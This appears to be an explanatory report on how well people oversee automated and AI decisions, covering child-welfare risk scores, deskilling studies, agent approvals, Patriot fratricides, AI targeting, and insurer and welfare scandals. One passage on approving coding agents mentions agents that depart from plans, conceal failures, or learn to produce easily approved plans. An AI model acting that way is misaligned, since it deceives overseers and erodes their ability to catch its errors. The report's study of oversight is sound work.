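A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let De-Arteaga and colleagues study something that would be unethical to test deliberately. When someone calls the county's child-protection hotline, a worker decides whether to send an investigator. Starting in August 2016, workers saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would later remove a child from home or receive another report. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or higher, the software labelled the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

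For some families, the software wrongly read parts of the record as zero and so miscalculated the score. Most of the errors were small. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

Suppose two families both have a displayed score of 12. The score is correct for one family, but the other would have scored 17 if the fault had not hidden part of its history. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated nearly 60 percent of the families whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. If they had simply followed the display, they would have investigated both groups equally often. They seem to have had good reason for the difference, because after investigation the agency accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15 percent of the second.

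Workers who ignored the software would also have produced this pattern, so the researchers checked whether the tool had changed their decisions. The share of calls that led to an investigation stayed at about 45 percent, but workers investigated 71 percent of the cases that belonged in the mandatory category, up from 58 percent before the tool existed. They were evidently using the score and correcting some of its errors.

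Workers were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66 percent of all the cases that the software labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of those that should not have had the label. The nine-point difference shows some ability to recognise false alarms. The label did not necessarily cause all the investigations of false alarms, because some families' correct scores may have been just below the cut-off and they may have given workers other reasons for concern.

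Corrections were also lopsided in an older case from Maryland, where sentencing recommendations contained calculation errors. A study cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to go along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. People may correct one kind of error more readily than the other, so a single catch rate can hide how often they miss the other kind.

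The hotline workers had several advantages over the physicians in the heart-sound experiment. They had heard the call, which the software had no access to. They could also open the family's records, which still had the correct information, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers think all of this probably helped, but could not test each factor separately.

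As in the heart-sound experiment, however, the workers overrode individual errors but do not seem to have realised that a software fault was causing them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have detected the problem if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, but add that such a display might instead have discouraged them from opening the original records.

The "correct" score is also only a prediction, so the study doesn't show how often workers made the right decision about a child. It is good evidence that they corrected errors in the scores, because they departed from faulty scores in the direction of better ones.

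### Racial gaps at the hotline

In 2022, Cheng and colleagues used the same county's records to report that workers had reduced the racial gap that the tool would have produced alone. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). The table gives the share of children whose cases led to an investigation, excluding calls on which workers had no choice.

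| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The gap was much smaller for workers using the tool than for the tool alone, but only slightly smaller than it had been before they had the tool. Keeping workers in the process prevented the tool from widening the gap but did little to close it.

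The size of the simulated gap depends on the rule the researchers assumed. Their version of full automation would have led to investigations of 58 percent of all children, and a stricter cut-off could have produced a different gap. Equal rates would not prove fair treatment, since one group may have more children in danger or may be reported more often.

The corrected data reversed another result. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and workers using the tool were right for 46.5 percent. In the second, the tool was right for 48.4 percent and workers for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data show which is more accurate. An investigation can affect whether the agency removes a child, which is part of what the tool is meant to predict. Workers also say they are not trying to predict the outcomes used to score them.

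In the Colorado trial, by contrast, the tool seems to have reduced bias among workers. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Because workers and tools can each reduce the other's unfairness, a county needs to measure the racial gap before and after it introduces a tool.

### Drug alerts and optional AI in medicine

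When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may warn her about an allergy, a high dose or an interaction with another medicine. Many warnings describe a risk that she already knows about or that doesn't matter for this patient. If most warnings are like this, she may stop reading them, a problem called alert fatigue.

Suppose the software shows a user 50 warnings a day, two of which should change her order. Reading each one properly takes 30 seconds, so she would spend 25 minutes a day to find the two. If she dismisses every warning in two seconds, she spends less than two minutes but misses both. Missing useful warnings this way is underreliance, and it results from a sensible response to frequent false alarms.

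The hospital could hardly tell from the log whether a doctor had read the warnings. If only two of the 50 warnings called for action, a doctor who read them all and responded perfectly would override 48, or 96 percent, while one who dismissed them all unread would override 100 percent. To tell the two doctors apart, the hospital would have to check what happened with the two warnings that mattered.

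Removing useless warnings would help more than telling doctors to pay attention. If the hospital could remove 40 of the 48 useless warnings, reading the rest would take five minutes, and one in five would be worth acting on. But a rule that removes those 40 may also remove a useful one. Better alerts may not be enough either, since clinicians in the second trial at Penda Health in Kenya often failed to act on red alerts that experts considered sound.

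Records are also hard to interpret when staff choose whether to use the AI, as radiologists did in PRAIM, a German breast-screening study from 2025. If radiologists use the software mainly when a scan looks odd, they will find more cancers among the scans they read with AI even if it contributes nothing, because those scans contained more cancers to begin with. If they use it mainly for routine scans, the comparison will make the AI look worse than it is. Researchers can adjust for a woman's age or the clinic she visited, but a radiologist's first impression is rarely recorded. The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning women to screening with or without AI. A study like PRAIM is more informative about how radiologists work when they can choose whether to use it.

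### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents that write software often ask for permission before they edit a file or run a command. The approver is usually the user, who wants the task finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes research on the shortcuts experienced developers take. They may trust the agent to follow its plan, or assume that code is correct if it passes automated tests. Both shortcuts save time, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for. Experienced developers also rely on agents too much in an unfamiliar programming language.

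A high approval rate would be hard to interpret for the same reason as a high override rate for drug alerts. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a careful developer approves only three fewer than a careless one who approves them all. When a company publishes such a rate for its own product, the figure is self-reported, and readers also need to know what happened in the cases where approval was a mistake.

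### Why people defer in laboratories and override at work

Judges in Kentucky rejected most recommendations, while people in laboratory experiments often accepted wrong answers they could have caught. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because field researchers usually report the share of all advice that people reject, and laboratory researchers the share of wrong advice that they accept. Both figures are available for workers at the Allegheny hotline. They declined to investigate 34 percent of the cases labelled mandatory, which makes them seem independent, but they investigated 57 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake, which makes them seem deferential.

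The quality of the advice also differs. The heart-sound physicians believed their software was 96 percent accurate, which gave them reason to doubt themselves. Risk scores in court are much weaker. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac could explain less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending in Virginia. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a right answer already exists, and reluctance to follow algorithms in forecasts of human behavior. A judge who thinks a defendant is an exception to the forecast is harder to prove wrong when the decision is made.

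People at work also tend to know things the software does not. A hotline worker hears the caller's voice and the details of the allegation, whereas a laboratory participant often sees much the same material as the AI. This extra information justifies some overrides, but people can also use it to excuse bad ones. The bail judges had extra information too, yet most of them did no better than chance when they overrode the algorithm.

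Incentives can push people towards the advice or away from it. In interviews, Virginia judges said they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. This gives them a reason to reject advice to be lenient, even when the prediction behind it is sound. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra agreement probably did not reflect better judgement.

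Accountability may make people check recommendations more carefully, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which it reduced automation bias. But a person who must answer for a decision can also use the recommendation as cover. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders allowed longer sentences for high-risk offenders and did not recommend shorter ones for anyone, yet sex offenders' sentences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges who wanted to be lenient may have used low scores as cover. They did not test this directly, but if they are right, some of the agreement in court records comes from judges who had already made up their minds and used the score to justify their decisions.

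## Studies over months: whether people keep the skill to check

A radiologist who can catch an AI's errors in her first week with the software may be worse at it a year later. Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills they no longer used, but most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, too short to show such a loss.

Over months of using an AI, an expert might lose a skill, a novice might never acquire it because the AI does the work that would have taught her, or a person's confidence might change while her skill stays the same. To tell these apart, researchers have to test people without the AI and compare the results with the same people's earlier work, or with the work of similar people who never used it. Results with the AI switched on are a poor guide because good software can hide a decline in the user's skill.

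### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those on AI-free days in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

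Before the change, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations without AI, or 22.4 percent. The difference is 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed, but these were too rare to support a firm conclusion.

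The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests the doctors may have had less time or been more tired. But these figures leave out the screening examinations that had stopped, so the total workload probably rose by less than that.

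The patients may also have been different, though age can't explain much of the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 percent of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by nearly 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by six points. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, and that would tend to raise the rate. Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out, since the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

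The results from the days with AI are another reason for doubt. On those days, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, also below the earlier rate of 28.4 percent, though this gap could be due to chance. If the doctors had merely come to depend on the software, detection should have stayed high while it was on. Lower detection on both kinds of day fits better with a change in patients or working conditions, or with doctors becoming less attentive in general.

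Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these figures that AI may look better than it is in randomised trials if the doctors in the comparison group are used to having it and do worse without it. If this is right, some trials have overstated how much AI improves on the care patients received before it was introduced.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. People can perform worse without losing skill. In a study Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers interpreted the same scans with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI missed was 71 percent without it and 39 percent with it. A habit of waiting for the software's prompt might disappear after a few days without the software, while a lost skill would require retraining. The Polish study did not test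 whether detection recovered, and had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

### A longer study that found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a single centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the centre divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it, then tracked the results as a running total, which makes a slow drift easier to see.

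Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of examinations before the software was introduced continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial about the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from one centre, that none of the doctors were beginners and that some of the researchers had developed the AI system. The better doctors might have improved as much or more without AI. Inexperience doesn't explain why this study and the Polish one disagree. The editorial says the Polish decline was worst among less experienced doctors, but all of the Polish doctors were highly experienced.

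A loss of skill would have had far more time to show in the three-year study, so the Polish result is hard to treat as the normal effect of using AI. But a hospital can't assume that its own doctors will keep their skill, because neither study shows how the same doctors would have performed without the software.

### Learning a skill with AI's help

Researchers need to compare novices who use AI with a similar group that learns without it. A before-and-after comparison is not enough, because novices have no earlier skill to lose.

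In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran such an experiment with 52 programmers who were new to Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. A randomly chosen half had access to an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The quiz tested whether they could read code, find bugs and understand the main concepts, which people need to do to check AI-written code. The group with AI scored 17 percent lower, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. It was not significantly faster either, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

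Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and identified six patterns of use. In three, people kept thinking about the problem, for example by asking for explanations, and average scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent. In the other three, people left more of the thinking to the AI, and average scores ranged from 24 to 39 percent. But people chose their own way of working, and those who asked for explanations may already have been better or more motivated programmers.

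The study also tested learning in a single sitting. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says the quiz covered concepts people had used "just a few minutes before". The gap could shrink as the programmers gain experience with Trio, or grow if they keep delegating to AI.

In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) describes experiments that tested people after they had studied with AI. Barcaui found that students who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than students who had studied traditionally. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, those who used a GPT-4 tutor did 48 percent better in maths practice but later scored 17 percent lower than the comparison group in an exam without it. Students whose version of the tutor gave hints instead of solutions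 improved even more in practice and did not score detectably lower than the comparison group in the exam.

People can also learn from AI and keep what they learned. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants access to an AI assistant, then tested everyone under supervision without it. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

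The largest improvement that Fan reports came from a trial by Kumar and colleagues, in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them but did none of the work. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Skill may therefore depend on whether the person checks the AI or the AI checks the person. The clinicians at Penda Health decide before the software comments, so they at least continue to practise making decisions.

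Most of these experiments tested whether people could do a task themselves, which is not quite the same as spotting an AI's mistakes in it. The programmers' quiz came closest to testing the skill a reviewer needs.

### When confidence changes and skill does not

Physicians in the heart-sound experiment lost confidence without becoming less accurate, and people with a chatbot in the puzzle experiment gained more confidence than accuracy. Both changes occurred within a single session, so they do not show what happens after a year.

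An employer should still distinguish these changes in confidence from lost skill, because the remedy is different. A physician who has started to doubt herself without good reason will override the AI too rarely, but retraining would waste her time. Showing her how often she is right without the AI would probably help more. A physician who credits herself with the AI's successes has the opposite problem and may see no need to practise.

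Override records can't show why a reviewer disagrees with the AI less often than she did a year ago. She may have lost skill or confidence, or the AI may have improved. A test without the AI would show whether her skill has changed.

### Does overseeing AI agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to an agent get less practice looking for evidence and questioning what they see, so their skill and vigilance fade. They then approve the agent's actions for poor reasons, such as a fluent explanation. If a developer uses these approvals to train the agent, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve, which would make careful review even less likely.

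The evidence they cite is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

| Step in the argument | Evidence cited includes | How far it supports the step |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation reduces critical thinking | Research on AI use and critical thinking; a doctor's account of why he gave up AI note-taking software | The personal account illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is |
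| Skill and vigilance fade | The Polish colonoscopy study; Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment; a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI | The colonoscopy study covers months, but the doctors were not overseeing agents; brain activity is not a test of skill |
| People approve actions for poor reasons | Studies of developers who supervise coding agents | Shows that people take shortcuts, not that they take more of them over time |
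| Agents learn from careless approvals | Research on chatbots that flatter users and agents that conceal failures | An analogy; the paper itself calls the loop "potential" |

In the table, only the colonoscopy study compares professionals' unaided work before and after they began to use AI, and its result is disputed. The claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them is therefore mostly an inference from other kinds of work. The claim could understate the effect, because the Polish doctors in the colonoscopy study still carried out every examination themselves, whereas someone who only approves an agent's steps gets much less practice.

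Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder. But to show that people fail to adapt, researchers would have to follow people who supervise agents and test them repeatedly.

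### Keeping reviewers in practice

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that staff regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. They suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors could get a break, different work or retraining. They do not test these proposals. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff performance. Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well clinicians work without AI, but says researchers still need to test whether they are useful.

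The colonoscopy studies provide some incidental evidence on rotation, because doctors in both continued to do many examinations without AI. At the Polish centres, these made up 47 percent of the later examinations, and detection still fell, though it did not fall at Okumura's centre. Neither study had a group that always used AI, so rotation may have prevented a larger decline. But if the Polish doctors did lose skill, working without AI about half the time was not enough to prevent it.

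For novices, the tutor that gave hints is the closest thing to a tested remedy, because Bastani and colleagues compared it with both an ordinary chatbot and no AI. But withholding answers can leave beginners stuck. Fan describes a semester-long trial of 329 students, in which those given specific instructions by an AI had nearly three times the odds of revising their work as those given only prompts to reflect. The trial measured revisions, so it does not show which group learned more.

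A change in one doctor's skill is hard to measure from ordinary work. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in her detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a hospital would need about 800 of her unassisted examinations before the change and 800 after it. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the first period. Testing her on recordings with known growths would work much better, because every recording would give her a growth to find.

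A hospital could give each doctor such a test before it introduces the software and repeat it every year with new recordings of similar difficulty. Part of the test should include AI advice, some of it wrong, because a doctor who finds growths well on her own may still have stopped questioning the software. To find out whether regular days without the AI help, the hospital could randomly assign some doctors to them and compare their scores with those of doctors who always use it.

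## Inquiries and investigations after harm

When automated decisions do serious harm, parliaments, armed forces, lawyers and journalists investigate. They can interview staff and read internal documents to learn who had warned of the problem, what managers rewarded, and what a reviewer could see when she made her decision. Experiments and logs rarely show these things.

An inquiry can't show how often review works. Suppose reviewers at one agency catch 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, and reviewers at another catch 50. Investigators looking into a death at either agency would find a reviewer who had missed an error, and nobody would hold an inquiry into the errors that reviewers caught. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time.

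### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and launches missiles at threats. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as a US Army psychologist. He explains that a Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator approves, while one in automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

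The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. Patriot operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. That night the icon indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the Patriot crew. Their equipment sent the coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in line with their rules for self-defence.

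The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, most of which were in place before the icon appeared. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's reply equipment had failed, probably without warning its crew. The battery lacked a second set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators could not see the wider airspace. They had the authority to wait, but they had learned to fire early and trust the system, so they had little reason to think they should. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

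Even this account is uncertain. Theodore Postol, a weapons analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected in The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) that the battery's data recorder had apparently not been running, leaving no reliable record of what the operators saw. He also asked how the software could have mistaken an aircraft for a missile that flies more than twice as fast.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before a Patriot fired, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at the battalion's command post ordered crews to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the extra human step turned his order into an order to fire. The first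 available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's account, which differs from Hawley's. According to Central Command, operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident as they heard each other's reports, and the command centre ordered the launch. If Hawley is right, the Army needed clearer controls, whereas Central Command's account suggests it needed checks that were not prone to the same error.

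Patriots fired at nine real missiles and two allied aircraft, so about one target in six was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, so Patriots shot down about one allied aircraft per 20,000 sorties. Neither figure measures how well the crews reviewed the system's conclusions. To measure that, investigators would also have to count the false alarms that people rejected. People did reject some. A journalist travelling with a Patriot unit, quoted by The Register, saw operators watching false targets when a technician from the manufacturer ran in shouting "Don't shoot!"

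The investigations are better evidence of what the Army knew. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 that warned against relying on automatic mode, and an investigator later told him it had predicted everything that happened. In the years between, the Army had cut crews' training and used less experienced operators. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports an Army briefing which acknowledged that officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air. This resembles the loss of skill through disuse that Bainbridge described.

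### AI-assisted targeting

More recent military systems suggest targets faster than people can investigate them. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing anonymous intelligence officers, reported that Israel's military had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. The military denied using AI to identify militants. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't check either account against the military's records.

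The US military's main system, Maven, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and recommends targets and weapons. The journalist Katrina Manson says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that language models, including Anthropic's Claude, raised its capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. She describes an initially sceptical soldier who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" without much idea of why the software had flagged each target. A rate of 5,000 a day averages one target every 17 seconds, but each review can take longer because many people can work at once.

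On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. At least 168 people died, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval compound. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the military's official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. An optional check of the intelligence behind a target might have caught the error, but it is unclear whether anyone did it.

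It is also unclear whether AI selected the school. Former officials blamed people, because people had supplied the outdated data. But whether a person or AI picked the target, a reviewer who checked it against the official database would have seen the same outdated data. She would have needed time to check other sources, such as the school's own website.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Even if this is true of the Minab strike, it doesn't settle whether a person had verified the target, which members of Congress had asked in March. At a September hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI may suggest targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics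 warn*).

In November, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's early use in Somalia, challenged the claim that AI makes strikes more precise. It found that civilian harm increased when the US military introduced the system, and found no evidence that the system had reduced harm. This doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes can change for other reasons.

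### Denials in batches

At the American health insurer Cigna, time pressure came from the design of the review process. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on its PxDx system, which compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for a given diagnosis. If the claim doesn't match the list, the system marks it for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches, without opening the patient's file. One recalled that 50 took about ten seconds.

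Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, so the doctors could not have reviewed the claims properly however conscientious they were.

The documents also show why Cigna wanted such cheap reviews. Executives estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so a real review would have cost more than it saved. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. It also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled.

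Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine tests and denies nobody care because the review happens after treatment. It also disputed that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but gave no details.

Appeal results are weak evidence of how often such denials are wrong. ProPublica reported that, according to a congressional committee, members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which cover mostly older people, appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and about 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. That means patients successfully appealed roughly 16 of every 100 refusals. The 80 that were not appealed might all have been right or all wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from roughly 16 to 96 percent. These refusals were also a different kind from the PxDx denials.

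Cigna members sued the company in California in 2023, alleging that it had failed to conduct the "thorough, fair, and objective" review the state requires, according to The Hospitalist. In March 2025, a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. Plaintiffs in a separate Minnesota lawsuit accuse UnitedHealth of using a program called nH Predict to end payment for older patients' nursing care too early. According to the complaint, managers pressed staff to keep patients' stays close to the program's predictions. UnitedHealth says the program is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a judge dismissed several claims but let the breach-of-contract claims go ahead. Neither ruling decided whether the companies' reviews were adequate.

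### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

A reviewer with plenty of time can still lack the information to judge a recommendation. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used software to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors. The software treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they received no explanation of the score. However long officials spent on a file, they could not tell whether the score was high because of a missing document or because of the parent's nationality.

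The official did have the documents, and the authority had the power to stop payments and demand money back. For years it interpreted the law to mean that parents who had made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution, had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. An official could therefore find a real mistake, apply the rule as instructed and ruin a family. Better error detection would not have prevented this, and might have made it more common.

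In its December 2020 report on the affair, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts that had upheld the harsh interpretation. The software was only one cause. Investigators had also treated whole groups of parents as suspects, for example because they all used the same childcare agency. Nobody knows how much of the harm would have happened without the risk scores.

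### Robodebt and Petrov

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when people stop checking. Software compared benefit payments with annual earnings from the tax office, spreading those earnings evenly across the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, the software would divide her earnings by 26 and count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits. Previously, an official would usually have investigated the mismatch, perhaps by asking the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the benefit recipient had to prove the debt wrong. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

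Individual review would probably have helped here, because an official with a payslip could have caught many of these errors in minutes. However, people did notice the underlying fault, but no one was both willing and able to stop the scheme. Government lawyers had warned before the launch that the method did not fit the law, and tribunal members later ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. Each ruling cancelled one person's debt while the department went on sending letters. A royal commission exposed these warnings in 2023.

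The best-known case of a person rejecting a machine's warning began just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a civilian airliner with 269 people on board, and the Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation, as Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None*. The system soon reported four more launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches.

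Petrov could check the alarm against his own idea of how a nuclear war would begin, which did not depend on the satellites. The Patriot crew had been taught to trust their system, and they lacked the picture of the surrounding airspace that might have given them a reason to doubt it. But Petrov's case is no better than the others as evidence of how often review works, because people remember him for being right. The same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack if it had been small.

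### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the person closest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main examples are Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose until the plane stalled. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, though Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun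 to replace them.

Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mostly just after a highly publicised accident, not in every case. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame went to the manufacturer rather than the operators. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the software. Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

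The cases above fit her idea only partly, because the operators escaped formal blame, as apparently did everyone else. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready", because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and put it down to hindsight. Central Command decided against any disciplinary action. It also found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and the British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

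In the Netherlands, responsibility eventually reached the government, which resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority, though prosecutors declined to open a criminal case. Before the resignation, officials had treated the parents as fraudsters for years. Robodebt likewise put the burden on the people who received the letters, until the royal commission and a later inquiry criticised ministers and senior officials. In both countries, the people the system targeted were the first to suffer for its faults, and they had even less control over it than an operator would.

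At Cigna, the denial letters carried a doctor's signature, and journalists named several of the doctors and reported how many claims each had denied, but the lawsuit is against the company. These doctors had more choice than a missile crew with one minute to act. A doctor who signs tens of thousands of denials a month without reading the files can reasonably bear some of the blame, even if her employer designed the process.

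The strongest match is a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The case was still unresolved when Elish wrote about it. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but she was the only one to face criminal punishment.

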